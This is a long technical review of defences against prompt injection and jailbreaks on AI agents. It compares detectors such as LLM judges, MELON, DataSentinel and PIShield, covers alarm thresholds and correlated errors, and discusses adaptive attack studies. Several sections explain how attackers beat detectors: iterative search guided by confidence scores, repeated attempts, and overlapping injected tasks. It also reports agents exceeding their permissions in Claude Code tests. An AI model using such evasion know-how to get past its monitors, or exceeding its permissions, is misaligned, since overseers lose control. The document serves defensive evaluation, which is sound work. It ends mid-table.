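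The judge reads the whole conversation, because an attack can build up over several harmless-looking messages. It first sets aside any framing, such as a claim that the request is for a novel or a research paper, and identifies what the user actually wants. It then assigns the request to one of five categories:

- an ordinary work instruction, such as formatting a table;
- a request for general facts;
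- a question about safety, such as how to recognise a phishing email;
- a request for detailed methods of causing harm;
- an attempt to change or bypass the chatbot's rules.

Next, the judge gives a draft verdict and a level of harm, then criticises its own draft. If the draft verdict was "attack", it must consider whether the text might be a legitimate instruction in blunt language. It then gives a final verdict with high, medium or low confidence. The software converts this into a score from 0 (certainly safe) to 1 (certainly an attack), with 0.4 and 0.6 for unsure verdicts either way, and flags anything above 0.5. An operator could send the unsure cases to a person, although Le and colleagues don't report doing so.

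The judge's test set had 929 prompts. The 770 harmless ones came from real chatbot traffic and included "traps", legitimate but complex commands that resemble attacks. The other 159 were attacks generated by a program that had GPT-4o revise each one until it worked against the chatbots. The program didn't revise them against the judge, so this was still a static test for the judge.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Seconds per prompt |
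|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 40% | 16% | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI's guard model) | 89% | 74% | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Judge on Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 82% | 87% | 0.84 | 1.52 |
| Judge on Gemini 3 Flash | 80% | 92% | 0.85 | 2.02 |
| Judge on GPT-5.1 | 98% | 79% | 0.87 | 4.04 |

These figures imply that the version in use caught 138 of the 159 attacks and flagged about 30 harmless prompts, or 4%. The version on GPT-5.1 flagged only three harmless prompts but missed 34 attacks. The precision and recall of Amazon's commercial filter imply that it flagged nearly every harmless prompt and missed most of the attacks. Results this bad look more like a fault in the set-up than a property of the product.

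The test provides little evidence about detecting hidden instructions in documents, because its attacks are messages typed by users. Many are disguised requests for harmful content, which this report counts as jailbreaks, and most of the judge's categories concern such requests. The comparison is therefore also rather unfair to Prompt Guard, which is meant to detect something narrower.

Zhu and colleagues' results are more relevant to screening documents. They used a simple prompt to have GPT-4o look for malicious instructions in the output of AgentDojo's tools. GPT-4o raised no false alarms on the harmless tasks but missed at least a fifth of the attacks.

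The form of the answer matters a good deal. Le and colleagues' method had a higher F1 score, with every model they tried, than a set of OpenAI instructions that asks for the verdict directly. Adding the models' built-in reasoning to the method made the results slightly worse. Taking a weighted average of several judges' scores helped little. The best single judge scored 0.88 in that comparison and the best combination of three scored 0.90, but most of the larger combinations did worse than a smaller one they contained. The judges may be making many of the same mistakes.

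Delay is the main drawback. A second and a half is tolerable once per message, but it adds up quickly if the judge has to check every tool call. The same text can also get different verdicts, even with the model's temperature set to zero, which makes it harder to explain why the system blocked a message.

### Comparing the agent's actions with the task

Meta's *AlignmentCheck* looks for actions that don't fit the user's request, whereas the methods above look for suspicious text. It can therefore catch an injection that reads like an ordinary instruction. The guard model receives a few worked examples, then checks the agent's whole record so far, including its reasoning and actions, against the user's stated goal. This requires a capable model but no special training. Meta used Llama 4 Maverick.

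*Cybersecurity for Agents*, a summary on the education site DeepLearning.AI, reports that AlignmentCheck detected 83% of attacks on a private Meta dataset, with a false-positive rate of 2.5%. On AgentDojo, LlamaFirewall as a whole reduced the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.7%. Vaughan (2026), in *LlamaFirewall and Codex CLI*, gives separate figures of 7.5% with Prompt Guard 2 alone and 2.9% with AlignmentCheck alone. Most of the protection therefore comes from the slower check, and the classifier adds about one percentage point. (The summary also gives 3.3% for Prompt Guard 2 on AgentDojo. The two figures probably reflect different alarm settings.)

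The check takes more computation as a job goes on. If the guard rereads the whole record at every step and each step adds the same amount of text, it reads 210 steps' worth of text over a 20-step job. Caching can reduce the computation, but a long job will still take much more to check than a short one.

An agent often has to do things the user didn't mention, such as opening a calendar before booking a flight, and these steps probably cause the false alarms. There is little independent evidence on how often false alarms happen, and it is not encouraging. Wizwand's leaderboard *Malicious activity detection on AgentDojo* lists a May 2026 comparison in which LlamaFirewall caught 37 of 38 attacks but raised 21 false alarms. Judging by the other entries, the test included about 55 harmless runs, which would make the false-positive rate about 38%. The test is small, the result is second-hand,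 and the settings may not match Meta's. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025) call AlignmentCheck experimental in *LlamaFirewall*.

Zhu and colleagues' MELON detects the same mismatch without relying on a model's judgement. The agent's next action should normally depend on the user's request, but if an injection has taken control of the agent, the action depends almost entirely on the text the agent has read. MELON therefore runs the agent a second time on the same tool results, replacing the user's request with a neutral one to summarise the content and follow any instructions in it. If the agent tries to email the same unknown address in both runs, the instruction to do so must have come from the content.

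The two runs may reach the injected task at different moments, because the original run still has the user's work to do. MELON therefore stores every tool call from the second run in a list, *H*. At each step it turns the tool calls in the original run, *C*, and those in *H* into short descriptions, and then into vectors φ that place similar meanings close together. It raises an alarm if

cos(φ(*c*), φ(*h*)) > 0.8 for any *c* in *C* and *h* in *H*.

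MELON compares tool calls by meaning rather than exact text, so two emails to the same recipient match even if their subject lines differ. It ignores the agent's text responses because two runs can word things differently while taking the same action. When complete outputs were compared instead of tool calls, the success rate of the strongest attack rose from 1% to 17%.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, MELON reduced the average attack success rate from 16% to 0.24%. The agent still finished 59% of its tasks under attack, compared with 21% for screens that block at every flag, because MELON intervenes only when the attack is working. A variant that also repeats the user's request to the agent raised task completion to 69%, the same as with no defence, with an attack success rate of 0.32%. MELON needs roughly twice as many model calls, but the runs can happen in parallel, so the delay grows much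 less than the cost.

MELON raised false alarms on nine of the 97 harmless tasks. In all nine, the user had told the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a web page. Zhu and colleagues argue that these are real security risks because nobody has checked the list. They have a point, but some people want an assistant to work through such lists, and MELON prevents that use.

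The method also cannot catch an injection meant only to produce a misleading answer, such as a recommendation to buy something expensive, because it monitors only tool calls. These injections made up 73% of the 66 successful attacks that the team examined.

MELON's full title calls it a provable defence, but the proof covers a version that averages the results of many differently worded second runs. The proof shows that the chance of error falls exponentially with the number of runs. In the paper's example of 100 runs, the bound is about 3 in 10,000 (the paper gives 1.8 in 10,000, apparently because of an arithmetic slip). However, 100 runs would take far too much computation, and the proof assumes that the runs err independently, which is unlikely because they all put the same text through the same model. The good results come from experiments with a single extra run.

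### The known-answer test

A known-answer test turns a model's weakness into a detector. The defender picks a random string, the key, and tells a separate detection model to repeat it while ignoring the text that follows. The suspect document comes next. If the document contains no instructions, the model should repeat the key. If it contains an injection, the model may follow that instead and forget the key. Write *g* for the detection model, *s* for the defender's instruction, *k* for the key and *x* for the document. The defender flags *x* when

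*k* does not appear in *g*(*s* + *x*).

The document's author can know how the test works and still not know the key, because the defender draws a new one at random.

An ordinary model is not very reliable in this test. It sometimes fails to repeat the key when the document is harmless, and sometimes repeats it despite an injection. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) reports false-positive rates of up to 10% and miss rates of up to 21% for one class of attack. It proposes making the detection model worse at resisting injections. This is safe because the model has no tools and the defender uses its output only to check for the key.

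The training works as a game with two alternating moves. In one, a simulated attacker adjusts injected texts so that the detection model still repeats the key while the protected assistant obeys the injection. In the other, the defender retrains the detection model on those texts. Let ℓ be the model's loss on the key, which is small when it repeats the key correctly. The defender adjusts *g* to minimise

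−(average ℓ on injected texts) + β × (average ℓ on clean texts),

so the model learns to lose the key when an injection is present and keep it otherwise. The number β sets how much weight false alarms get.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B in this way. They tested it on seven standard language tasks, such as spam detection and summarisation, with 35,700 injected samples from nine kinds of attack. The false-positive rate was close to zero in every experiment, and the detector missed at most 7% of attacks of any one kind. The detector was weaker when the injected task was the same as the user's task, for example when a spammer writes a message to get it labelled as harmless. Such a text may contain no competing instruction to distract the model from the key.

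The texts in those tasks are mostly short. *PIShield* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with DataSentinel, later tested it on longer documents. DataSentinel flagged every clean document in two question-answering sets, Musique and NarrativeQA. Perhaps a model trained to be distractible fails to repeat the key after several thousand words of any text. In its published form, DataSentinel may suit reviews and short messages but not reports or long web pages. It also took 0.75 seconds per text, because the model has to write an answer.

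### Reading the model's internal activations

Each layer of a language model represents the text read so far as a long list of numbers, called activations. Zou and colleagues proposed PIShield, which checks these activations for signs of an instruction instead of waiting for the model's answer. A model trained to follow instructions has to recognise them, so its activations should differ between plain information and a command.

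The team gave Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct 10,000 clean texts and 10,000 with an inserted instruction, and recorded the activations at the last token of each. For every layer, they then fitted a simple formula that turns the activations **r** into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(**w**·**r** + *b*))).

Here **w** is a list of weights, one for each number in **r**, and *b* is a constant. PIShield flags a text if *p* exceeds 0.5. It uses the layer that gave the most accurate results on examples that had been set aside. The language model itself does not change. No layer worked well in a version of Llama without instruction training, which supports the paper's explanation.

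Zou and colleagues compared PIShield with eight other detectors on six clean datasets and eight sets of attacks. The table gives averages for six of the nine detectors. They appear to have tested the 2024 version of Prompt Guard.

| Detector | False-positive rate | Recall | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI's classifier | 10.1% | 24.1% | 0.012 |
| Prompt Guard (2024) | 40.3% | 91.3% | 0.012 |
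| PIGuard | 0.7% | 29.8% | 0.013 |
| PromptArmor (a model as judge) | 1.3% | 54.1% | 1.044 |
| DataSentinel | 33.6% | 89.6% | 0.753 |
| PIShield | 0.5% | 98.6% | 0.033 |

PIShield is the most accurate detector in this comparison, and it is nearly as fast as the small classifiers because it processes the text once and generates no output. It needs access to a model's activations, which companies that sell closed models don't usually provide, but a defender can run a separate open model as the detector. PIGuard came first in Mozilla AI's comparison but misses about 70% of attacks in this one, which is a good reason not to choose a detector from a single ranking. This ranking also comes from PIShield's developers, Zou and colleagues, who built six of the eight attack sets. PIShield still caught 94% and 98% of the attacks in the two sets that others made.

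The larger doubt is about harmless text, since Zou and colleagues acknowledge that PIShield may flag text that legitimately contains instructions. PIShield learns to detect instructions of any kind, and the inserted ones in its training data came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary requests. Real email is full of harmless instructions, such as a colleague's request to send the slides by Friday. The clean datasets behind the 0.5% figure are mostly passages and questions, so they hardly test this problem, and an organisation should expect a higher rate on its own mail.

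GAVEL, another method that reads activations, looks for narrower concepts, such as making a threat or processing a payment. The defender then writes rules for which combinations to flag.

Zou and colleagues also tested PIShield against an adaptive attacker with full access to the assistant, the detection model and the weights in the formula. A program made 100 rounds of changes to each injected instruction, intended to keep the detector's probability low while making the assistant obey. On 100 samples from each of four datasets of short texts, PIShield missed 2% in one dataset and none in the other three. The team suggests that the two aims conflict because whatever makes an instruction effective also makes it recognisable.

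This test is more demanding than the ones most developers run on their own detectors, and the explanation is plausible. But the test covers only one type of automatic search, with default settings and a modest number of rounds, and the search may have missed some evasions. The team also does not report how often the altered instructions still worked on the assistant.

### Keeping a detector current

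A detector learns from the attacks its developers know about, so they have to keep adding new ones. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang et al., 2025) describes how Cisco does this for its commercial guard. It compares the job to antivirus work, where no product stops everything and much depends on how quickly the vendor responds.

Every night, a program collects new research papers, security blogs and vulnerability reports, removes duplicates and gives each item a priority from 0 to 5:

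*P* = (*T* + 0.5*M* + *S* + 0.5*E*) / 3.

*T* is the priority of the attack technique, *M* the priority of the models it affects, *S* the credibility of the source and *E* the ease of carrying out the attack. A high-priority technique (5) that affects fairly important models (4), comes from a source with low credibility (2) and is easy to carry out (4) scores 3.7. A language model drafts a report on each item that scores above a threshold, and an analyst checks the draft against the original.

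An analyst then writes a signature for attacks with a recognisable pattern. Signatures are text rules in YARA, a format that security teams have long used to identify malware. They miss paraphrases, but Cisco can release one without retraining anything. Before releasing a signature, the team runs it on all the prompts in its database to see which additional prompts it would block. The team then repeats the check with the complete guard and introduces the signature to customers gradually.

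Meanwhile, another program applies the new technique to a large set of harmful requests to produce training examples, so Cisco doesn't have to wait for enough real attacks. Both these examples and the harmless traffic need labels. Swanda and colleagues point out that errors in the harmless labels must be rarer than the false alarms the finished detector is allowed. If the target is one false alarm in 1,000 and one harmless label in 100 is wrong, nobody can measure whether the detector meets the target. Cisco combines labels from several language models, signatures, the original sources and human reviewers. The reviewers concentrate on texts with borderline scores and texts that the guard flagged for real customers.

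A retrained model is riskier to release than a signature, because it can change its verdict on texts that have nothing to do with the new attack. Cisco never alters a version that customers are using. It installs the new version alongside the old one, and over several days to weeks the team takes these steps:

1. It runs both versions on a selected set of prompts, and the threat analysts and the model's developers review the differences.
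2. It writes signatures to correct any systematic errors in the new version.
3. It runs the new version on live traffic in "shadow mode", recording the verdicts without acting on them.
4. It compares the two versions' recall, false-positive rates and overall share of flagged texts.
5. It moves customers over gradually and can return them to the old version at once.

The process is sensible, and the shadow stage is especially valuable because it uses real traffic without blocking anybody's work. But Swanda and colleagues give no figures for how long a new attack goes undetected or how much each update improves recall, so a customer can't tell how much protection the speed adds.

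Organisations without such a team can still adapt an existing detector. Meta recommends training Prompt Guard 2 further on the customer's own kind of text, which it says improves accuracy and reduces false alarms. The customer should set some of that text aside for testing, because a detector can learn the quirks of its training examples. One of Munirathinam's detectors, which looks for sudden changes in writing style, had a perfect F1 score on a synthetic test set from the same project, but when it was tested on 50 new business documents, it caught none of the 30 that contained injections.

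## Setting the alarm threshold

Many detectors give each text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The operator can adjust this threshold. Raising it reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more attacks.

Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms can make a detector miss many more injections. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors on the results that simulated tools return to an agent. At its default threshold of 0.5, PIGuard caught nearly three quarters of the injections in AgentDojo's tool results, but it also flagged 20% of the harmless results. With the threshold high enough to flag only 1% of harmless results, PIGuard caught 2% of the injections.

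To choose a threshold, an operator scores a sample of harmless texts and sets the threshold so that only a tolerable share score above it. *PVDetector* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks against single-purpose agents, does this with 100 harmless queries and a false-alarm limit of 1%. A sample of 100 is too small to estimate such a low rate precisely, because one false alarm in 100 is consistent with a true rate from nearly zero to about 5%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, an operator needs about 3,000 harmless texts with no false alarms.

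A threshold also suits only one trained version of a detector. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained the same model five times, changing only the random seed (the number that determines the random choices in training). The five versions were about equally accurate, but the threshold that gave the best F1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.90. Operators should therefore choose the threshold again whenever they install an update.

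A detector's score can greatly overstate the chance of an attack. Developers often train detectors on collections in which about half the texts are attacks (53% in Shire and Kim's), but attacks are rare in most real traffic. Even if a score of 0.99 correctly indicates a 99% chance of an attack in a half-and-half mix, the same score indicates only about a 1% chance where one message in 10,000 is an attack.

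### When attacks are rare

Let *a* be the share of items that are attacks, *R* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. Correctly flagged attacks make up *Ra* of all items and false alarms make up *f*(1 − *a*), so precision is

*P* = *Ra* / (*Ra* + *f*(1 − *a*)).

Suppose a company screens 1,000,000 messages, 100 of which contain an injection, using a detector with 95% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate. The detector catches 95 attacks and raises about 1,000 false alarms. Precision is 95 / 1,095, or about 8.7%, so a person who checks the alarms finds one attack in every 11 or 12.

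Even if the screen caught all 100 attacks, precision would rise only to 9.1%, whereas cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to 49%. At a false-positive rate of 1%, which researchers often use to compare detectors, the screen would raise about 10,000 false alarms and precision would fall below 1%.

Shire and Kim's best detector also becomes less precise as attacks become rarer. It had an F1 score of 0.988 on a test set in which about half the texts were attacks. From its error rates, they calculated that its precision would be 89% if one text in 10 were an attack, 43% if one in 100 were, and 7% if one in 1,000 were.

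Whether 1,000 false alarms are too many depends on what happens to the flagged messages. If the software silently drops them, one sender in a thousand has reason to complain. If a person has to read each one, as analysts in a security operations centre (SOC) do with many intrusion alerts, the work may take days.

### Repeated attempts

If a screen misses a share *m* of attacks and an attacker makes *n* independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets past is

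1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ.

If a detector misses 5% of prompt injections and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets past it is 64% for 20 attempts and 92% for 50. These are not attack success rates, because the assistant may still ignore the injected instruction.

Assuming that attempts are independent can overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success. Suppose the screen misses half the attacks of one kind, which accounts for 10% of all attempts, and catches everything else. The overall miss rate is 5%, so if attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 64% chance of getting at least one attack through in 20 attempts. If each attacker knows only one kind of attack, and 10% know the kind that works, only about 10% of all attackers will get anything through in 20 attempts. But an attacker who finds out which kind works and uses only that kind is almost certain to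 succeed.

Some evidence suggests that attempts succeed or fail together. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) ran the same automated jailbreak search twice against a model with no added defences. The two runs tended to succeed on the same harmful requests, with a correlation of 0.62 (0 means no relation and 1 means complete agreement). An attacker gains nothing by resending an identical text to the same classifier, because the score does not change. But an attacker who learns from failures will do better than the formula predicts, and can reuse one successful text against other organisations with the same screen.

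Failed attempts also help the defender. If the company blocks the sender after the first alarm, the attacker gets something through only if the first attempt succeeds, which has a 5% chance. This assumes that the attacker can't switch accounts and that someone acts on the alarm, which is less likely when nine in ten alarms are false. Munirathinam's prompt-shield automates a version of this defence by keeping a record of each source. In one test, after ten mildly suspicious messages from one source scored below the alarm threshold, it blocked another mildly suspicious message from that source.

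### Combining two screens

Two screens can share blind spots, just as a guard and its assistant can. If every text must pass both screens and each misses 5% of attacks, together they miss 0.25% when their errors are independent and 5% when they miss the same attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed give the general formula for miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂ whose errors have correlation ρ:

*m*₁₂ = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

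*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) applies a measured correlation to the 5% case and gets 1.67%, nearly seven times the figure under independence. That corresponds to a ρ of about 0.3, so even a moderate correlation removes much of the benefit.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, counted how often different guards missed the same dangerous actions. The test set contained 560 dangerous actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database. The guards were a set of 174 text rules and four language models acting as judges. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions, and both missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the rules and one of those judges both missed only 1.3%, about the rate expected if their errors were independent.

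Yang converts such results into a number of independent layers,

*n* = ln *m*₁₂ / ln *g*,

where *g* is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates. Two screens that each miss 5% count as two layers if they jointly miss 0.25% and as one if they jointly miss 5%. The two judges above count as 1.3. Yang found no clear advantage in taking judges from different companies.

The result favours pairing a model with a non-model screen, but only if that screen performs well. The rules were not written for cloud and infrastructure cases, and they missed 53% of them. Adding rules for that area cut the rules' misses by about a fifth, but caught nothing that all three judges in a set had missed. The tests were also static, and combined detectors can do much worse against an attacker who adapts to them.

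More screens usually mean more false alarms. *WAInjectBench* (2025) combined several injection detectors for web agents and found that the combined false-positive rate was nearly the sum of the individual rates, because the detectors flagged different harmless texts. In the example with a million messages, a second screen of the same quality would catch at most five more attacks and could add 1,000 false alarms, which would lower precision to just under 5%.

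Requiring two screens to agree has the opposite effect. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a two-stage check on its actions. gu-log (2026), a blog that summarises Anthropic's figures, reports that the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls, while the full check wrongly flagged 0.4%. But the full check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than it should, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone. *Measuring the Permission Gate* independently tested the same check on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a significantly higher miss rate, partly because the check did not cover file edits.

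### Why models make the same mistakes

Besides sharing base models, detectors often learn from the same public collections of attacks or from labels produced by the same larger model. If a collection lacks some kind of attack, every detector trained on it may detect that kind poorly.

General language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more wrong answers, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Buying two of the best models may therefore provide less variety than it seems to.

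The 60% figure measures how often wrong answers match, so it cannot be used in the formula for two screens, which needs the rate at which both detectors miss the same attack. A detector can miss an attack in only one way, so two detectors that miss the same attack always give the same wrong answer.

Judges may miss the same cases because some cases are harder than others, as well as because the judges had similar training. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separate programmers wrote software to the same specification. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if the failures were independent. In Yang's data, the difficulty of the cases accounted for 32% to 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on the method. The cause of the rest remains an open question.

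Detectors with different training can complement each other. Liu tested several on BIPIA, a benchmark that plants injections in emails, tables and code answers, with each detector set to flag 1% of harmless texts. A small classifier called Sheltron caught 87% of the injections that changed how the assistant did the user's task, while a judge built on the general model Qwen2.5-7B caught 1%. The judge did better on one class of code attacks, catching 61% to Sheltron's 16%. Nearly every detector, including these two, caught at most 20% of the injections that asked for an unrelated, harmless task.

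### False alarms on ordinary traffic

Liu also measured false alarms on 7,504 passages from business emails, software documentation and educational web pages, and on harmless tool results from two agent benchmarks, produced by running the correct tool calls for each task with no attack present. The table gives percentages for six of the fifteen detectors. All columns except the last show false alarms at the default threshold. A task counts as blocked if the detector flags any of its results.

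| Detector | Ordinary text | AgentDojo results | AgentDojo tasks blocked | τ-bench results | AgentDojo recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 69.4 |
| Horizon-Labs | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 82.2 |
| Wolf Defender | 3.1 | 0.9 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 73.8 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8 | 30.1 | 69.1 | 66.9 | 0.5 |
| PIGuard | 9.4 | 29.5 | 59.8 | 11.0 | 2.1 |
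| Prismor-1.5B | 57.7 | 6.5 | 17.5 | 46.2 | 72.2 |

The best detectors raise few false alarms on tool results, but the worst raise so many that they would make an agent nearly useless. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a banking tool's message confirming a password change. ProtectAI's detector shows that the false-alarm rate on ordinary text doesn't reliably predict the rate on tool results. But detectors that raised many false alarms on one agent benchmark generally did so on the other, so this tendency is fairly stable.

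A detector that flagged none of the 1,533 harmless results in the τ-bench set could still have a false-alarm rate of nearly 0.2%, about twice the rate in the example with a million messages. Both benchmarks are also simulations, and real tools return messier text.

Benchmark rates may not carry over to deployment, partly because formatting can affect them. When Liu removed the markup from software documentation, PIGuard's false-positive rate on it fell from 24.6% to 5.6%. Benchmark rates may also reflect overlap with the training data. PIGuard caught 95% of BIPIA's injections at a 1% false-positive rate, but its developers had trained it on 1,116 BIPIA texts. Munirathinam similarly argues that some detectors' reported false-positive rates are below 1% because their training and test texts come from the same source.

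Subject matter also has a large effect on the false-alarm rate. Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0.1% of Liu's ordinary passages, but Shire and Kim found that it flagged 10% of security-related prompts from public collections and 22% of harmless prompts they wrote to resemble attacks. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports false alarms on 5.7% of harmless retrieved documents, mostly ones with instruction-like language, such as technical manuals. Jailbreak classifiers have the same problem. Those in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) wrongly flagged 1.5% of one set of chemistry questions and 26% of a harder set.

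Shire and Kim warn that their rates on difficult texts do not predict the rate in a real deployment, which depends on how common such texts are. Suppose a detector flags 10% of harmless messages about security and 0.1% of all other harmless messages. If 1% of a company's messages concern security, the detector flags about 0.2% of harmless messages overall. In a security team's mail, where the share might be half, it flags about 5% of them.

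## Testing the screen against attackers who adapt

In a static test, each attack gets one attempt, and the developers may have trained on similar ones. A real attacker can rewrite a message that failed and send it again. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, measured the difference by giving an attacking model up to ten attempts at each of 300 harmful requests. Against the small open model Qwen2.5-7B with no added defence, a fixed set of prompts succeeded 34% of the time, while the attacking model got 74% of the requests answered. With the best defence in the study, the figures were 10% and 45%. The attacking model's first attempts did about as well as the fixed prompts, so most of the increase came from trying again.

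A static test can also fail to show which of two defences is better. On Llama 3.1-8B, Bayoumi and colleagues compared a safety reminder placed after the user's message with a method that marks the message as data. Fixed prompts succeeded about equally often, 8% of the time against the reminder and 7% against the marking. With ten attempts, attackers succeeded 16% of the time against the reminder and 31% against the marking. These were jailbreaks on small models, so the percentages may not apply to indirect prompt injection, but an attacker can revise a planted instruction in the same way.

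### What a fair test specifies

"Adaptive" can describe very different attackers, so a useful test specifies what the attacker knows, what feedback they get and how many attempts they can make.

Security researchers normally assume that attackers know how a defence works, since they can buy the product or read the paper. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls an attacker who uses this knowledge "defence-adaptive" and one who keeps querying the system and revising the attack "iterative-adaptive". A test may include either kind or both.

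*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. The attacker may see everything inside the model, only its output probabilities, or only its final output. A detector's confidence score also gives the attacker feedback. If a change of wording lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.7, the attacker learns that the change helped, even though the detector still blocks the text.

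The number of attempts belongs in the measure itself. Let *s*ᵢⱼ be 1 if attempt *j* on test case *i* succeeds and 0 if it fails. The attack success rate after *k* attempts on each of *N* cases is

ASR(*k*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ max(*s*ᵢ₁, …, *s*ᵢₖ),

the share of cases in which at least one attempt worked. Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat reported in February 2026, show how much *k* matters. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time and 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Anthropic's extra safeguards reduced the second figure to 57.1%. If attempts were independent, a 17.8% chance would become near certainty within about 25 attempts, so some cases must be much harder than others. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked, which is a good reason to ask what the agent was doing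 as well.

A fair test also reports how much ordinary work the system still completes.

### Twelve defences and a persistent attacker

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions released a study in which they attacked 12 published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The team adapted the attack to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

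Three of the defences change the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after the outside text. Three train the model on examples of attacks. Four are separate detectors: ProtectAI's classifier, PIGuard, Prompt Guard 2 and Google's commercial Model Armor. The last two, DataSentinel and MELON, rely on information the attacker is not supposed to have, such as a secret key or the wording of a second run.

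For the agent tests, the team used 80 cases from AgentDojo and a search program. A language model proposed an injection, the program tried it on the defended agent, and another model graded how close it came to working. The program kept a varied set of promising candidates and repeated the process to improve them, up to 800 times per case. When the target had a detector, the attacker also received the detector's verdict and confidence score after each attempt.

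Results in the table are percentages, except for the number of attempts. All columns except the last are for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the median includes only cases where the search succeeded.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks finished | Static attack success | Search success | Median attempts | Search success on GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 30 | 100 | 13 | 75 |
| ProtectAI | 39 | 15 | 90 | 30 | 81 |
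| PIGuard | 39 | 0 | 71 | 46 | 49 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 72 | 26 | 94 | 21 | 75 |
| Model Armor | 59 | 28 | 90 | 22 | 56 |
| MELON | 58 | 0 | 89 | 20 | 71 |

The search succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of the four detectors and 71% of the time against PIGuard. But with PIGuard, the agent finished only 38 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 72 when it had no detector. Nasr and colleagues doubt that this resistance would hold at a tolerable false-positive rate. Liu's results support this doubt, since PIGuard missed nearly all of AgentDojo's injections at a stricter threshold. Prompt Guard 2 had little effect on either the agent's ordinary work or the attack.

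GPT-5 Mini is perhaps the clearest warning about static tests. With no defence at all, it resisted every static attack, and the search still succeeded in three quarters of the cases. (ProtectAI's figure for this model is higher than the undefended one partly because the team left out attack goals that the detector made impossible.)

The other defences did no better. Static attacks on the two prompt-based defences for agents had success rates as low as 1%, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. The attack on DataSentinel worked in every trial, using injected tasks that overlapped with the user's own, a weakness close to the one DataSentinel's developers had reported. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about MELON's design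 and 95% with it.

The team also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote injections for agents running on ten models with five defences. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but they did not know which defence was present, if any. Each challenge was beaten by at least one participant. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, people collectively succeeded in all 29 and the program in 69%. The comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them competed with a single run of the program. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

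The contest makes it unlikely that the detectors failed only because the search could see their scores. A company should still withhold the scores, because seeing them can only help an attacker.

Most individual submissions failed. In the challenge with Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 0.4% of submissions succeeded with MELON, compared with 11.1% without it. Attackers still beat MELON, but a defender might be happy to make them need nearly 30 times as many submissions per success. However, on one setting of GPT-5, submissions succeeded slightly more often with MELON than without it, and each comparison covered only one pair of tasks.

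Nasr and colleagues conclude that detectors are useful because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks, but that adding more of them does not fix the underlying weakness. The team assumed that attackers have plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how much effort it takes to beat each defence. The study therefore shows that a determined attacker can get through, but provides much less evidence about how many real attackers would make the effort.

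Earlier work by Zhan and colleagues in 2025 had similarly shown that defences for agents could look robust on standard benchmarks but fail against attacks optimised to beat them.

### Guarding a known secret

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, found one defence that did hold. Most of the team work for Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing. They gave a chatbot three secrets, including a login token, and had another model try to extract them through messages. Both models were Gemini 2.5 Pro with its built-in safety filters off. The attacker sent ten messages per round, then built on the most successful ones and tried new approaches. In April 2026, the team ran more than 20,000 attacks across nine configurations, one of them undefended.

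A program scored each reply from 0 to 1, giving 0.30 for each secret it contained and smaller amounts for the chatbot's name or phrases from its instructions. After 25 rounds, most of the defences looked fairly good. The team then continued until a reply scored at least 0.9, the score for revealing all three secrets, or until 500 rounds had passed.

| Defence | Rounds until a score of 0.9 |
|---|---|
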